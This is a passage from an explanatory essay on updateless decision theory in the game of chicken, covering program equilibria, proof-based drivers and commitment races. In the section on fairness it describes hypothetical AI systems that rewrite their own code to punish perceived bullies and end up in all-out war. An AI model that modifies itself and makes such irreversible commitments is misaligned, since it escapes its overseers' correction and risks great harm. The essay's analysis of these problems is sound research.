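Demski therefore considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. Alice keeps applying UDT, but from a prior that gradually takes in more of her past observations, so she would pay Omega for a while and then stop. He offers this condition mainly to show how UDT can conflict with learning, and doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality.

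In chicken, delayed learning can make Alice harder to exploit. Suppose she plays the same Bob every week, starts out firm, and gives way for good after five crashes. If Bob is a predictor, he can make her give way by daring every week. He loses 50 in the five crashes and then gets 0 each week, whereas he would lose 1 each week by swerving, so daring leaves him better off only if they play more than 50 games. If she gave way at the first dare, he would be better off daring even in a single game. The delay hurts Alice if Bob really is committed, but she crashes five times instead of every week.

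In the essay, Demski imagined a critic who objected that any departure from updatelessness gives the agent a reason to make itself more updateless. He answered that he knew of no proof that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later gave such a proof for UDT1.1, the version that compares whole policies. It shows that if an agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, and not on how it thinks, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

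The proof assumes a fixed prior and a fixed set of possible observations. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because the agent's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Such an agent also assigns probabilities to more propositions as it thinks. They conjecture that a similar theorem would hold under further conditions on such an agent's beliefs. Their existing result doesn't rule out that an open-minded Alice who expects her awareness to grow would make herself closed-minded before she meets Bob.

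## What happens when two updateless agents meet?

So far, only Alice has been updateless. If Bob is updateless too, a firm policy may look as good to him as it does to her. Whether they crash depends largely on how closely his reasoning is tied to hers.

### Exact copies

Suppose Alice and Bob run the same program, receive the same inputs and move at the same time. They must then use the same policy, so their moves can differ only if the policy is random. If each dares with probability *q*, and each makes its own random draw, Alice's expected payoff is

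−10*q*² − *q*(1 − *q*) − 0.5(1 − *q*)² = −9.5*q*² − 0.5.

Each copy's expected payoff is highest when *q*, the probability of daring, is zero, so both swerve and get −0.5. In the ordinary game, either driver would then gain by daring alone, but a copy can't change its policy without the other copy's policy changing too.

As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, only evidential and functional agents reach this answer. The randomized equilibrium is the only policy that two updateless causal agents could share without either wanting to deviate, and it gives each an expected payoff of about −0.53.

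The copies' answer also depends on how bad it is for both to swerve. If each driver got −0.8 instead of −0.5 when both swerve, the expected payoff would be −9.8*q*² + 0.6*q* − 0.8, and the best *q* would be about 3%. The pair would lose 1.6 in total when both swerve but only 1 when one does, so a small risk of crashing would be worth taking for the chance that their moves differ. This would raise the expected payoff only slightly, from −0.8 to about −0.79. With the original payoffs, the pair loses 1 whether one or both swerve, so it gains nothing when their moves differ.

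If a shared coin flip decides which driver must swerve, each gets an average of −0.5 in both versions. With the original payoffs this is no better than both swerving, but in the harsher version it is much better than separate random draws. To use the coin, the copies need a way to tell themselves apart, such as which car is on the left. If each was equally likely to get either car, they don't need the coin and can follow the policy "dare on the left, swerve on the right". UDT1.1 compares policies of this kind, which map inputs to acts. The copy on the right then accepts −1, much as an updateless Alice pays Omega after seeing heads.

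These calculations assume that each copy cares about whichever car it finds itself in. Wei Dai points out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT has no natural way to represent such values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world rather than what happens to "me". He lists this among the theory's unsolved problems.

Swerving can be Alice's better choice even if Bob isn't an exact copy of her. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *c* that his reasoning mirrors hers and he makes the same move, and that otherwise he will swerve. Daring then averages −10*c* and swerving gets her −0.5, so she should dare only if *c* is below one in twenty. If he might dare for other reasons, she has even less reason to dare. But nobody has a settled method for working out *c* for two agents whose programs differ. Dai notes that UDT assumes an agent can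 read its own source code and reason mathematically about its connection to other agents, which humans can't do.

### A few causal drivers among the copies

Updateless copies do well against each other, but a causal agent they can't identify may do better. Dai imagines a population that consists mostly of agents following UDT or timeless decision theory, with a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, and the causal agents get higher payoffs than the others.

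Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose also that one agent in twenty is causal and the rest are updateless. The updateless agents cooperate, as they would with a twin, and average 1.85, while the causal agents defect and average 2.85.

The same thing can happen in chicken. If 2% of drivers are causal and the rest are updateless copies who swerve, a causal driver who knows this will dare. He crashes only into other causal drivers and averages −0.2, while an updateless driver averages −0.51. Daring wouldn't help the updateless drivers, because they would all dare together and crash into each other. But the causal driver's advantage is more limited than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a causal agent earns 1 more than his neighbours for as long as they cooperate.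 In chicken, the advantage disappears once one driver in 19 dares, because crashes then cancel out the gains from daring.

This weakens the argument that a causal agent would make himself updateless if he could. A causal driver in this population would rather stay causal, as long as nobody can tell that he is. If other drivers could recognise him and he could predict their policies, they could be firm towards him in particular, and he would swerve. They might also threaten to stop cooperating with everyone if causal agents appeared, but that would deter only people who choose their decision theory with the threat in mind, not agents who are causal by accident. Dai leaves open what the puzzle implies, and thinks game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.

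### The same game one level up

Suppose that Alice and Bob are both updateless but aren't copies, and that each can predict the other's policy. A coin decides who moves first, and the other player sees that move before replying. A player with the firm policy dares whether moving first or second. A player with the yielding policy makes the best move against the other's policy if moving first, and if moving second, does the opposite of what the other player did.

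If both agents are yielding, the first mover dares, foreseeing that the other will swerve. Each wins half the time, for an average payoff of −0.5. If only Alice is firm, Bob swerves whether he moves first or second, and if both are firm, they crash.

| | Bob's policy is yielding | Bob's policy is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's policy is yielding** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice's policy is firm** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

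These payoffs are the same as in the original game, so choosing between the firm and yielding policies is itself a game of chicken, with the same three equilibria. Under UDT, Alice should choose the policy that is best by her prior, which here depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to be firm. If she treats his policy as independent of hers, she should be firm when that probability is below 1/19, or about 5.3%, and yielding when it is above.

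If Alice and Bob each believe that one updateless driver in fifty is firm, both choose the firm policy and crash. If each believes that one in ten is firm, neither does, and they average −0.5. Both estimates are wrong, because everyone is firm when the estimate is low and everyone yields when it is high. Only an estimate of one in 19 can be accurate, because drivers are then indifferent between the policies and one in 19 of them can be firm. If successful policies spread through a population, the share of firm drivers would also drift towards one in 19, and the population would approach the randomized equilibrium with its occasional crashes.

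Alice might hope to escape by thinking one step further than Bob. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* worked through what happens when both try this. If Bob would swerve against a driver who always dares, Alice wants to become one. But if Alice would swerve against such a driver, Bob wants to become one too, so she had better not be disposed to swerve. Yet if she dares even against a driver who always dares, she is already one herself, and two such drivers crash. The reader concluded that neither swerving nor daring against such a driver could be right.

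Some people expect very intelligent agents to find a way out of this, even if humans can't see one. In the same discussion, Martín Soto argued that greater intelligence may not help, because the problem gets harder as the players get smarter. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but has no better chance against a copy of itself. Smarter agents can likewise find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. Soto accepts that the ability to coordinate might grow faster, but considers this an extra assumption that needs its own support.

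Two agents playing chicken could both be determined to reach a Pareto optimal outcome and still crash, because each had a different one in mind. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and that is true of every outcome in the table except the crash.

### When the players want the same thing

UDT works much better when the players' interests don't conflict. Vladimir Slepnev, who built an early formal model of the theory, shows in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that if all players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them their highest possible expected payoff. Suppose the players follow the joint plan that is best for their shared goal. If Alice changes her part, the result is a different joint plan, which can't be better. So she can follow her part without first proving detailed theorems about how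 the other players think, as long as they are rational enough to follow theirs.

One reader replied that this justifies Alice's assumption that the others use UDT, but doesn't remove the need for it. If they used something else, her part of the best plan might be a mistake. Slepnev agreed with this wording and said that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a formal version of the result and shows that the converse fails. As in the choice between $10 and $20, players who share one payoff can be stuck in an equilibrium that isn't the best one. The paper also shows that agents who have each learned an optimal plan can fail together if their plans differ.

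Drivers could crash even if they cared only about their combined payoff. The total is −1 if at least one of them swerves and −20 if they crash, so "Alice dares and Bob swerves" is as good a plan as the reverse. If each driver follows the plan in which he or she dares, they crash even though they have the same goal. "Both swerve" is an equally good plan, and a driver who follows it avoids a crash whichever plan the other follows.

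Slepnev's result doesn't apply to actual chicken, because Alice and Bob rank the outcomes differently and no joint plan gives both of them their highest payoff. Slepnev excludes the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. He suggests extending the result to games in which some group of players can guarantee each of its members the highest possible payoff, but chicken doesn't qualify either. Alice alone can't guarantee herself a payoff of 0, and together she and Bob can guarantee it for only one of them.

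Another proposal in that discussion uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Agents who maximise their expected payoff using its answers end up in a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has three, so the oracle's answers would determine who wins. Slepnev was once excited about such oracles, but he came to think that one would need "a will of its own" to lead players to good outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. He doubts that decision theory will ever replace game theory, and had predicted that work on agents who read each other's code would produce a "zoo of solutions" with no single best one.

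### Programs that read each other

If Alice and Bob can read each other's code, each can make their own move depend on the other's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other's program and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by switching to a different program.

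His main example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate. If only one does, it defects against the other player. The equivalent program in chicken swerves if the other program is identical and dares otherwise. If both players submit it, they both swerve and each gets −0.5. A player who switches to another program gets at most −1, because the opponent's program then dares. Mutual swerving is therefore an equilibrium here, unlike in the ordinary game.

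But there are many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others can't stop them from getting. In chicken, that minimum is −1, because a player who swerves never loses more than 1. The players can therefore divide a total loss of 1 in any way. For example, Bob could always swerve while Alice dares half the time, which gives her −0.25 and him −0.75. When players can read each other's code, chicken has infinitely many equilibria instead of three, and they can't work out which one to choose just by reading the code.

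The one-sided outcomes also remain equilibria. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium without randomization in the ordinary game is also an equilibrium of the game between programs, however much the programs learn about each other. If Alice submits "always dare" and Bob submits "always swerve", neither gains by changing. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs playing the prisoner's dilemma with full access to each other's code, and every population they tried ended up cooperating. This result is a poor guide to chicken, because both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium of the ordinary game, whereas a player who is winning at chicken would do worse if both swerved.

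Comparing program texts is also dangerous in chicken. If Alice and Bob write truce programs that differ by a single space, the texts don't match, so both programs dare and the players crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same mistake would only lose them the benefits of cooperation.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues removed the need for identical code by having programs look for proofs about each other's behaviour. Programs can also use simulation, as in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). One such program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. The small probability ensures that a chain of simulations eventually ends. If we replace cooperating with swerving, two of these programs always swerve in chicken, even if their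 code differs. An opponent who always dares nearly always crashes into one. This makes mutual swerving more robust, but it is still only one equilibrium among many.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that players who choose their programs independently can reproduce any pattern of joint behaviour, even one that would normally require a shared coin. In chicken, Alice could toss a coin to choose between a program that dares and one that swerves, and Bob could submit a program that reads hers and does the opposite. They would never crash, and each would average −0.5. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, and this arrangement isn't one, because Alice does better by submitting the daring program every time, and Bob can't tell from its text whether she tossed a coin.

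### Drivers who prove things about each other

*Modal Chicken*, a LessWrong post, applies the proof-based approach directly to chicken. Its drivers look for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or in stronger systems. Each stronger system adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove a contradiction. (Some proof-based versions of UDT include a step called "playing chicken with the universe", but this is a different idea: the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take, which, as Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains, prevents it from drawing absurd conclusions about its options.)

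The post's first reasoning driver, CarefulBot, swerves if it can prove that its opponent will dare, and otherwise dares. Readers found that two CarefulBots dare and crash, contrary to the post's argument that they swerve. If one swerved, it would have proved that its opponent dares. But its opponent is a copy that makes the same move, so it would have proved something false, which can't happen in a sound system.

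One reader proposed calling this driver BoldBot and using the name CarefulBot for one that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. The new CarefulBot swerves against itself, because if it could prove that its copy would swerve, both would dare, and the proof would again be of something false. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes an agent with the same rule, called ContrarianBot, and notes that it gives way to itself but can't prove that it does.

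The same reader claimed that when two of the new CarefulBots use systems of different strength, the one with the stronger system wins. The reader later doubted the proof, but the claim is correct, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

Suppose Alice has the stronger system. Bob dares only if he can prove that she will swerve, which means proving that her search for a proof fails. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that her search fails would also prove that her system is consistent. Her system contains his, so he would have proved his own system consistent too, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. He therefore finds no proof and swerves. Alice's axioms include the consistency of Bob's system, so she can follow this argument, prove that he will swerve, and dare.

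BoldBots reverse the result. BoldBot's rule is CarefulBot's with the two moves exchanged, so the stronger BoldBot proves that the weaker one will dare, and swerves. Duclaux and colleagues proved a general theorem in their own system that exchanging the two actions throughout both programs also exchanges the outcome, and they checked it with the proof-checking software Lean. A better reasoner can therefore win or lose at chicken, depending on what it does when it can't find a proof.

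| Drivers | Result |
|---|---|
| Two CarefulBots of equal strength | Both swerve |
| Two CarefulBots of unequal strength | The stronger dares and the weaker swerves |
| Two BoldBots of equal strength | Both dare and crash |
| Two BoldBots of unequal strength | The weaker dares and the stronger swerves |
| CarefulBot against BoldBot | CarefulBot dares and BoldBot swerves |

The last row follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that CarefulBot dares. If S is provable, BoldBot finds the proof and swerves. CarefulBot can then prove that BoldBot swerves, so it dares, and S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and CarefulBot wins whichever driver has the stronger system.

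The post also introduces AstuteBot, whose reasoning resembles that of an updateless agent facing a predictor. Its definition is unclear, and one reader complained that the post's paraphrases of it don't match. On a natural reading, AstuteBot dares if it can prove that its opponent would swerve on finding a proof that AstuteBot dares. Read this way, it behaves as the post claims, swerving against itself and against a driver who always dares, and beating the post's original CarefulBot, later renamed BoldBot.

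These results assume that a driver finds any proof that exists. Real programs must eventually stop searching, and Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search has failed can take longer than the search itself. They attribute several unsettled contests between programs to an open problem about how long such proofs must be. The stronger CarefulBot wins by proving that the weaker one's search fails, so a driver with only slightly more computing time than its opponent might not find the proof it needs.

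Stronger reasoning also doesn't help against a driver who doesn't reason. The post's NerveBot always dares. CarefulBot can't prove that NerveBot will swerve, so it swerves. BoldBot proves that NerveBot will dare, so it swerves too, as does AstuteBot. Someone who expects to meet any of these three would do best to submit NerveBot, but if both sides do this, the two programs crash. The people choosing the programs are therefore playing chicken themselves, and each has a reason to commit to the simplest program before the other does.

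## Why might agents race to commit before they have thought?

The two letter-writers in Schelling's story had a reason to swear their oaths quickly, but they already knew what they wanted to demand. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents who have a reason to commit before they have worked out what to demand. In a commitment race, each player gains by committing before learning about the other, so all of them commit too early.

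### The argument

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers do. These agents look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care how they came to have those options. If Bob has thrown out his steering wheel, a consequentialist Alice compares −1 for swerving with −10 for crashing. She swerves, whether or not Bob deserves to profit from what he did.

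Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. Concern for reputation can restrain them. A schoolchild who expects the bully to come back every day may refuse to hand over lunch money even once. But this restraint fails when one encounter matters more than everything that could follow it. Repetition doesn't reliably prevent exploitation either, because repeated games have many equilibria, including some in which one player keeps exploiting the other.

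If both drivers are consequentialists, the first to commit wins, provided the other finds out in time. Each would like to think carefully about what to commit to, but the other may commit in the meantime.

Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that 2% or 12% of drivers are already committed, and that the rest are perfect predictors. If she commits at once, her expected payoff is −0.7. If she first finds out which figure is right, she can commit at 2% and swerve at 12%, which raises her expected payoff to −0.6. But if the predictors commit while she is finding out, she has to swerve and gets −1. Thinking first is worthwhile only if the chance that they do so is below one in four.

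If Bob makes the same calculation and each expects the other to be quick, both commit at once. Alice calculated her figure of −0.7 by assuming that a predictor would still be free to respond to her. Bob has already committed and can't respond, so they crash. Both would have done better if both had waited.

The crash isn't inevitable, because if Alice foresees it, she has a reason to hold back. As in the choice between firm and yielding policies, she races only if she thinks few others will. But she has to make this estimate early, when she knows least about the other players.

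Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they have used their intelligence to see the danger and choose a better commitment. They will weigh the benefit of more thought against the risk of being late, but they will still commit sooner than would be best for everyone. He adds that he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of updatelessness, and that he is now glad he couldn't actually bind himself.

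### Two ideas of fairness

Two agents can lose a commitment race even if neither wants to exploit anyone. Suppose Alice and Bob could let a shared random draw decide who swerves, and each would accept any fair arrangement. They would still need to agree on what is fair.

Economists have several rules for choosing an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution picks the one with the highest product of the two players' gains, measured from what they get if they fail to agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could gain. With the original payoffs, both rules give the drivers equal payoffs because their positions are symmetric. But suppose Bob loses 20 in a crash instead of 10.

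| How often Alice wins | Alice's gain over a crash | Bob's gain over a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 (100% of her maximum) | 19 (95% of his maximum) | 190 |
| Two games in three | 9.67 (96.7%) | 19.33 (96.7%) | 186.9 |
| Half the time | 9.5 (95%) | 19.5 (97.5%) | 185.3 |

Alice always wins under Nash's rule, but Bob wins one game in three under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If Alice has committed to the first rule and Bob to the second, they crash over a difference of a third of a point.

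In Kokotajlo's version, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and commitment races, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later, and their commitments force them into all-out war. If they had thought longer, they might have realised that reasonable agents disagree about fairness and made commitments that allowed for that disagreement.

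Kokotajlo argues that such wars might not be as rare among AI systems as costly fights are among people. People are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could do it by changing its own code. It might also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

### First in logical time

The outcome of a commitment race depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it makes its own choice, so the winner need not be the first to commit. The same was true in the games where Bob moved first but predicted Alice's policy.

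This ordering is called logical time. Abram Demski illustrates it with a chess player who considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in logical time. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and doesn't try to define it formally.

A player who predicts another puts herself later in logical time. This helps in rock-paper-scissors, where she can choose the winning reply, but it can hurt her in chicken. If Alice works out that Bob will dare, her best reply is to swerve, and if Bob could foresee that she would work this out, he had good reason to dare.

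In 2009, Wei Dai noticed that racing to commit seemed to produce "stupid winners". If Alice has enough computing power to simulate Bob, but he has too little to simulate her, he appears to move logically first and win. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. Dai answered that Bob might not trust Alice to use less, as he can't simulate her to check. Yudkowsky also thought that if both players want to move first, probably neither will, but he had not yet worked out what would happen instead.

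In the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a 2019 post by Demski, Dai gave a more concrete case. A reader had proposed a proof-based version of UDT that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an ordinary human playing chicken against this program, with the program having enough computing power to simulate human decisions in its proofs. Dai said that he would dare, expecting the program to foresee this and swerve. The reader agreed that the human would win, because a program that reasons soundly can't prove that the human will swerve if he is going to dare.

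Even without simulating Bob in detail, Alice might think about the incentives in chicken and conclude that someone like him would already have committed. If that conclusion would make her swerve, she has a reason to commit before she reaches it, and she may not know in advance which line of thought will lead to it.

### How long should an updateless agent think?

UDT seems to remove the need to hurry. If Alice always follows the policy that was best by her prior, she can learn about Bob's commitment without giving in to it. But this assumes that she already knows which policy that is. An agent with limited computing power has to work it out, and *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that thinking longer is itself a kind of updating. As Alice calculates, she learns mathematical facts, some of which may be about what Bob will do.

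Dai had run into the problem by 2011, when he proposed a further version of the theory, UDT2, which he later republished in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his motivating example, agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once. A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, while B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to simulate A and prove what A will do. B then treats A's move as settled and defects. Dai calls this "unintentional simulation" because B never set out to learn A's move.

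Dai thought A should respond by turning itself into a different program, K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B discovers that A has become K, B does best to become K too, because otherwise A will defect.

UDT2 is supposed to find such solutions by itself. It differs from earlier versions in two ways:

- The agent chooses among programs it could turn itself into, instead of among outputs or mappings from inputs to outputs.
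- It takes into account how long it spends deciding, since other agents may respond to this as well.

The agent regularly interrupts its reasoning and asks how well it would do if it became each possible program now. One option is to keep thinking and ask again later. Dai hadn't worked out a precise formulation, and when he republished the proposal he wrote that he was "not very happy with it".

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B both gain if they become K. In chicken, an agent that expects its opponent to find out in time does best to become a program that always dares, so under UDT2 both players have a motive to change early. They will hold back only if their beliefs at the first interruption are good enough for them to see the danger. Demski noted in a 2019 post that even the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees almost nothing about the quality of such early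 beliefs. To hold back, an agent would at least have to recognise how poor its beliefs are.

An agent that solved this problem would be logically updateless. It would respond to each mathematical discovery in the way that was best according to its prior, just as an ordinary updateless agent responds to observations. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has explained why this is much harder than being updateless about observations. In the usual models, the agent has already done all its reasoning at the first moment, so it can pick a policy that its later selves follow without thinking. A realistic agent gets smarter over time. Its first self can't write down a response to every theorem it might later prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to it. The early agent then relies on a later one that is more capable and that it doesn't understand.

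Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise. It uses a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that works like a betting market and improves the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the results to choose a policy. The policy then determines how the agent will use the results of a much longer run.

Suppose Bob forecasts Alice's policy with a calculation so short that she can repeat it exactly. If she repeats it before choosing her policy, she learns his move, treats it as settled and does the opposite. Bob can foresee this, so he dares. If she instead chooses her policy before she has thought long enough to predict his move, she still regards his move as depending on her policy, so she decides to dare and he swerves.

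The method works only if the first run is the right length. If it is too long, Alice learns what Bob will do before she has chosen a policy, and if it is too short, her beliefs are still too unreliable for her to choose well. Demski found no principled way to set the length and called the method "just a dirty trick".

When both players use UDT, each wants to settle on a policy before the other's policy can influence the choice. Demski's later post is much less hopeful for this reason. It describes a UDT agent as trying to move first in every game while also wanting to know how everyone else will respond. Demski writes that when two such agents meet, "It's a race to make the most uninformed decision." Choosing a policy is harder than choosing a single act, yet the race leaves the agents less time to do it.

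Demski compares updateless players to two people who try to coordinate by writing down their decisions without seeing each other's slips of paper. Players who update can use experience to guess which equilibrium they are in. Updateless players have to choose before they use that experience, and nothing ensures that they start from the same prior. Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance, where players set aside what they know about their own positions, doesn't reliably solve this, because Alice can't tell which veil Bob is behind without using the knowledge she has set aside. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai still counted logical updatelessness among the unsolved problems.

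### The trade-off between learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto, who worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, concluded in 2024 that these failures all occur because an agent has to trade off the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of not responding to what it learns.

He illustrates this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks Alice for the $100 if the digit is even. Before she knows the digit, paying is the better policy, just as it was with the coin. If she calculates the digit first and acts on the result, she will refuse to pay when it is even, and Omega can predict this. But knowing the digit may be useful for other things, not all of which she can foresee. She faces this trade-off with every fact she might learn.

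In chicken, the relevant fact is Bob's move or his policy. Alice might seem able to get both kinds of benefit by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, since she doesn't have to act on what she knows.

Soto argues that this only moves the problem to the choice of whether to ignore a commitment. Suppose Alice learns that Bob has committed to daring, and then asks whether to ignore it. If her answer depends on what she has learned, she will see that ignoring it means a crash, so she will swerve. Bob can count on this, just as if she had never considered ignoring his commitment. If her answer doesn't depend on what she has learned, she is updateless about his commitment, and the question is again whether she chose well beforehand.

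Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent needn't avoid information. But he worries that two agents with different priors may choose different ways of responding to information, and that they must choose before they can safely learn about each other.

An agent can commit to ignoring some facts but not others. If Alice could learn three facts, there are eight sets of facts she could commit to ignoring, and with ten facts there are 1,024. A real agent can't consider every set, because some include facts she has never thought of. Even examining a commitment can be risky, because she may have to think about the very things she wanted to be updateless about in order to find out what it would make her ignore.

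Soto leaves open the possibility that some agents will avoid a race. An agent might learn from experience that some subjects are usually safe to think about, and very capable agents might recognise these well enough to coordinate easily. But their judgement of what is safe would depend on their priors. Soto thinks it is less likely than not that most superintelligent agents would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and could easily reach good agreements.

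### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One participant in the discussion of Soto's argument proposed that an agent should update on anything it works out by reasoning, but stay updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it wouldn't rush to commit before it had thought. It would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. It would lose out when Omega used a digit of pi instead, but the participant doubted that such cases are common. In a 2019 post, Demski similarly still favoured being updateless about observations, but found the idea hard to make sense of for mathematical facts.

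The first of Soto's two objections was that the line between reasoning and observation isn't sharp, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in his attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The participant answered that an agent can draw the line for itself, counting whatever arrives through its inputs as observation and whatever it calculates internally as reasoning. This rule is clear enough to follow but can give odd results. Alice swerves if she deduces in her head that Bob's program always dares, but she may hold firm if she reads the same result from a pocket computer.

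Soto's second objection, which is more serious for chicken, is that some agents might gain by ignoring the line even if everyone agreed on where it was. If Alice updates on whatever she can deduce and Bob is logically updateless, he can commit to daring in a way that is easy to deduce, and she will give way. She could safely adopt the proposal if she were sure everyone else would, but agents with different priors may have made other commitments before they had thought enough to agree.

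The participant accepted that the agent would lose something in such cases, but suggested that it could limit the loss by other means, such as building a second agent to hold firm on its behalf. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose one before it had thought much, so it might choose badly. The proposal therefore helps an agent avoid making hasty commitments itself, but does not protect it from an opponent that rushes to commit.

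### How deep is the problem?

Yudkowsky doubts that capable agents would race at all. In his view, commitment races arise only between agents who act foolishly when someone appears to be committed. If the other side committed to an unfair demand, he would refuse it just often enough to make it unprofitable, so nobody could gain by committing to such a demand early. He is especially suspicious of any argument implying that the player with less computing power should win. He began work on timeless decision theory because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational agents must defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion here.

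Kokotajlo largely accepts this about agents who deserve to be called rational. He had limited his argument to consequentialists, and an agent who turns down unfair offers even when it loses by doing so isn't one in his sense. He worries that people may build AI systems that are consequentialists. If they ask experts what rationality is, they will mostly hear about causal or evidential decision theory, or about best responses to an opponent. An AI system might also start out as a consequentialist and get caught in a race before it could change itself into something better.

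Dai disagrees with both of them about how much anyone knows. He isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai can't see how to generalise it into even an informal decision theory. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and says others who tried got stuck in about the same place. He calls it a fundamental challenge to decision theory. He thinks agents may have no better strategy than to race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

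Yudkowsky replied that he too sees a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties a solution should have, and hadn't derived one from first principles. So the two agree that the theory is unfinished, and differ mainly over whether very capable agents would finish it in compatible ways.

Soto asked Yudkowsky to suppose that Alice punishes demands that exceed her standard of fairness. Bob could instead punish her according to how far her standard is from his, which gives her a reason to adopt his. Each is trying to shape the other's incentives, and it isn't obvious why one of them should win. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward an opponent for going one level higher, and would refuse the demands of anyone who tried. Soto agreed that some agents would do this, but asked why most should. Refusing Bob's demand also hurts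 Alice, even if Bob is the foolish one.

Kokotajlo ended up with a middle position. He agrees with Dai that there may be no simple algorithm in the family of causal, evidential and updateless theories that does well in a world where many different agents learn about each other and make commitments. Many ordinary people might do better than the best of these algorithms. But he expects things to go better than the argument alone suggests. Realistic agents have histories, and natural selection or culture may have given them defences against exploitation. The more common such defences are, the less an agent gains by committing aggressively. An agent could also put off thinking about hostile opponents until it has settled on a good way to bargain.

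Kokotajlo took some comfort from human society, where kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it, even though most people would pay a ransom for someone they love. Dai was less reassured because he thought people are bad at resisting threats, including empty ones, and that AI systems that learn from people may be no better. Kokotajlo still considered the risk high enough to make the problem one of his main priorities.

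The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives a more confident answer. It argues that the agents aren't short of time. Alice can think for as long as she likes, provided she commits before simulating Bob and keeps her own reasoning short enough for him to simulate. Bob can do the same. Since neither has seen the other's commitment, each has a reason to choose a moderate one that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

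The post also proposes a rule meant to limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie and commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both sides end up with 47%. The losses are much larger when the claims overlap by more. If each side claims *d* percent, with *d* at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent, so claims of 60% leave them with 20% each, and claims of two thirds leave them with nothing.

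Within days, the post's author had become less confident in its main argument. By 13 April he put the chance that it worked at 75%, because two agents who are thinking about what to commit to might imagine each other accurately by accident. On 16 April he reported a flaw that might be fatal. Alice could add an exception to her commitment, under which she gives way to any opponent who committed before he could have known about the exception. On the post's own assumptions, she loses nothing by adding it, because such opponents would have committed anyway, and giving way to them avoids a crash without encouraging anyone to commit.

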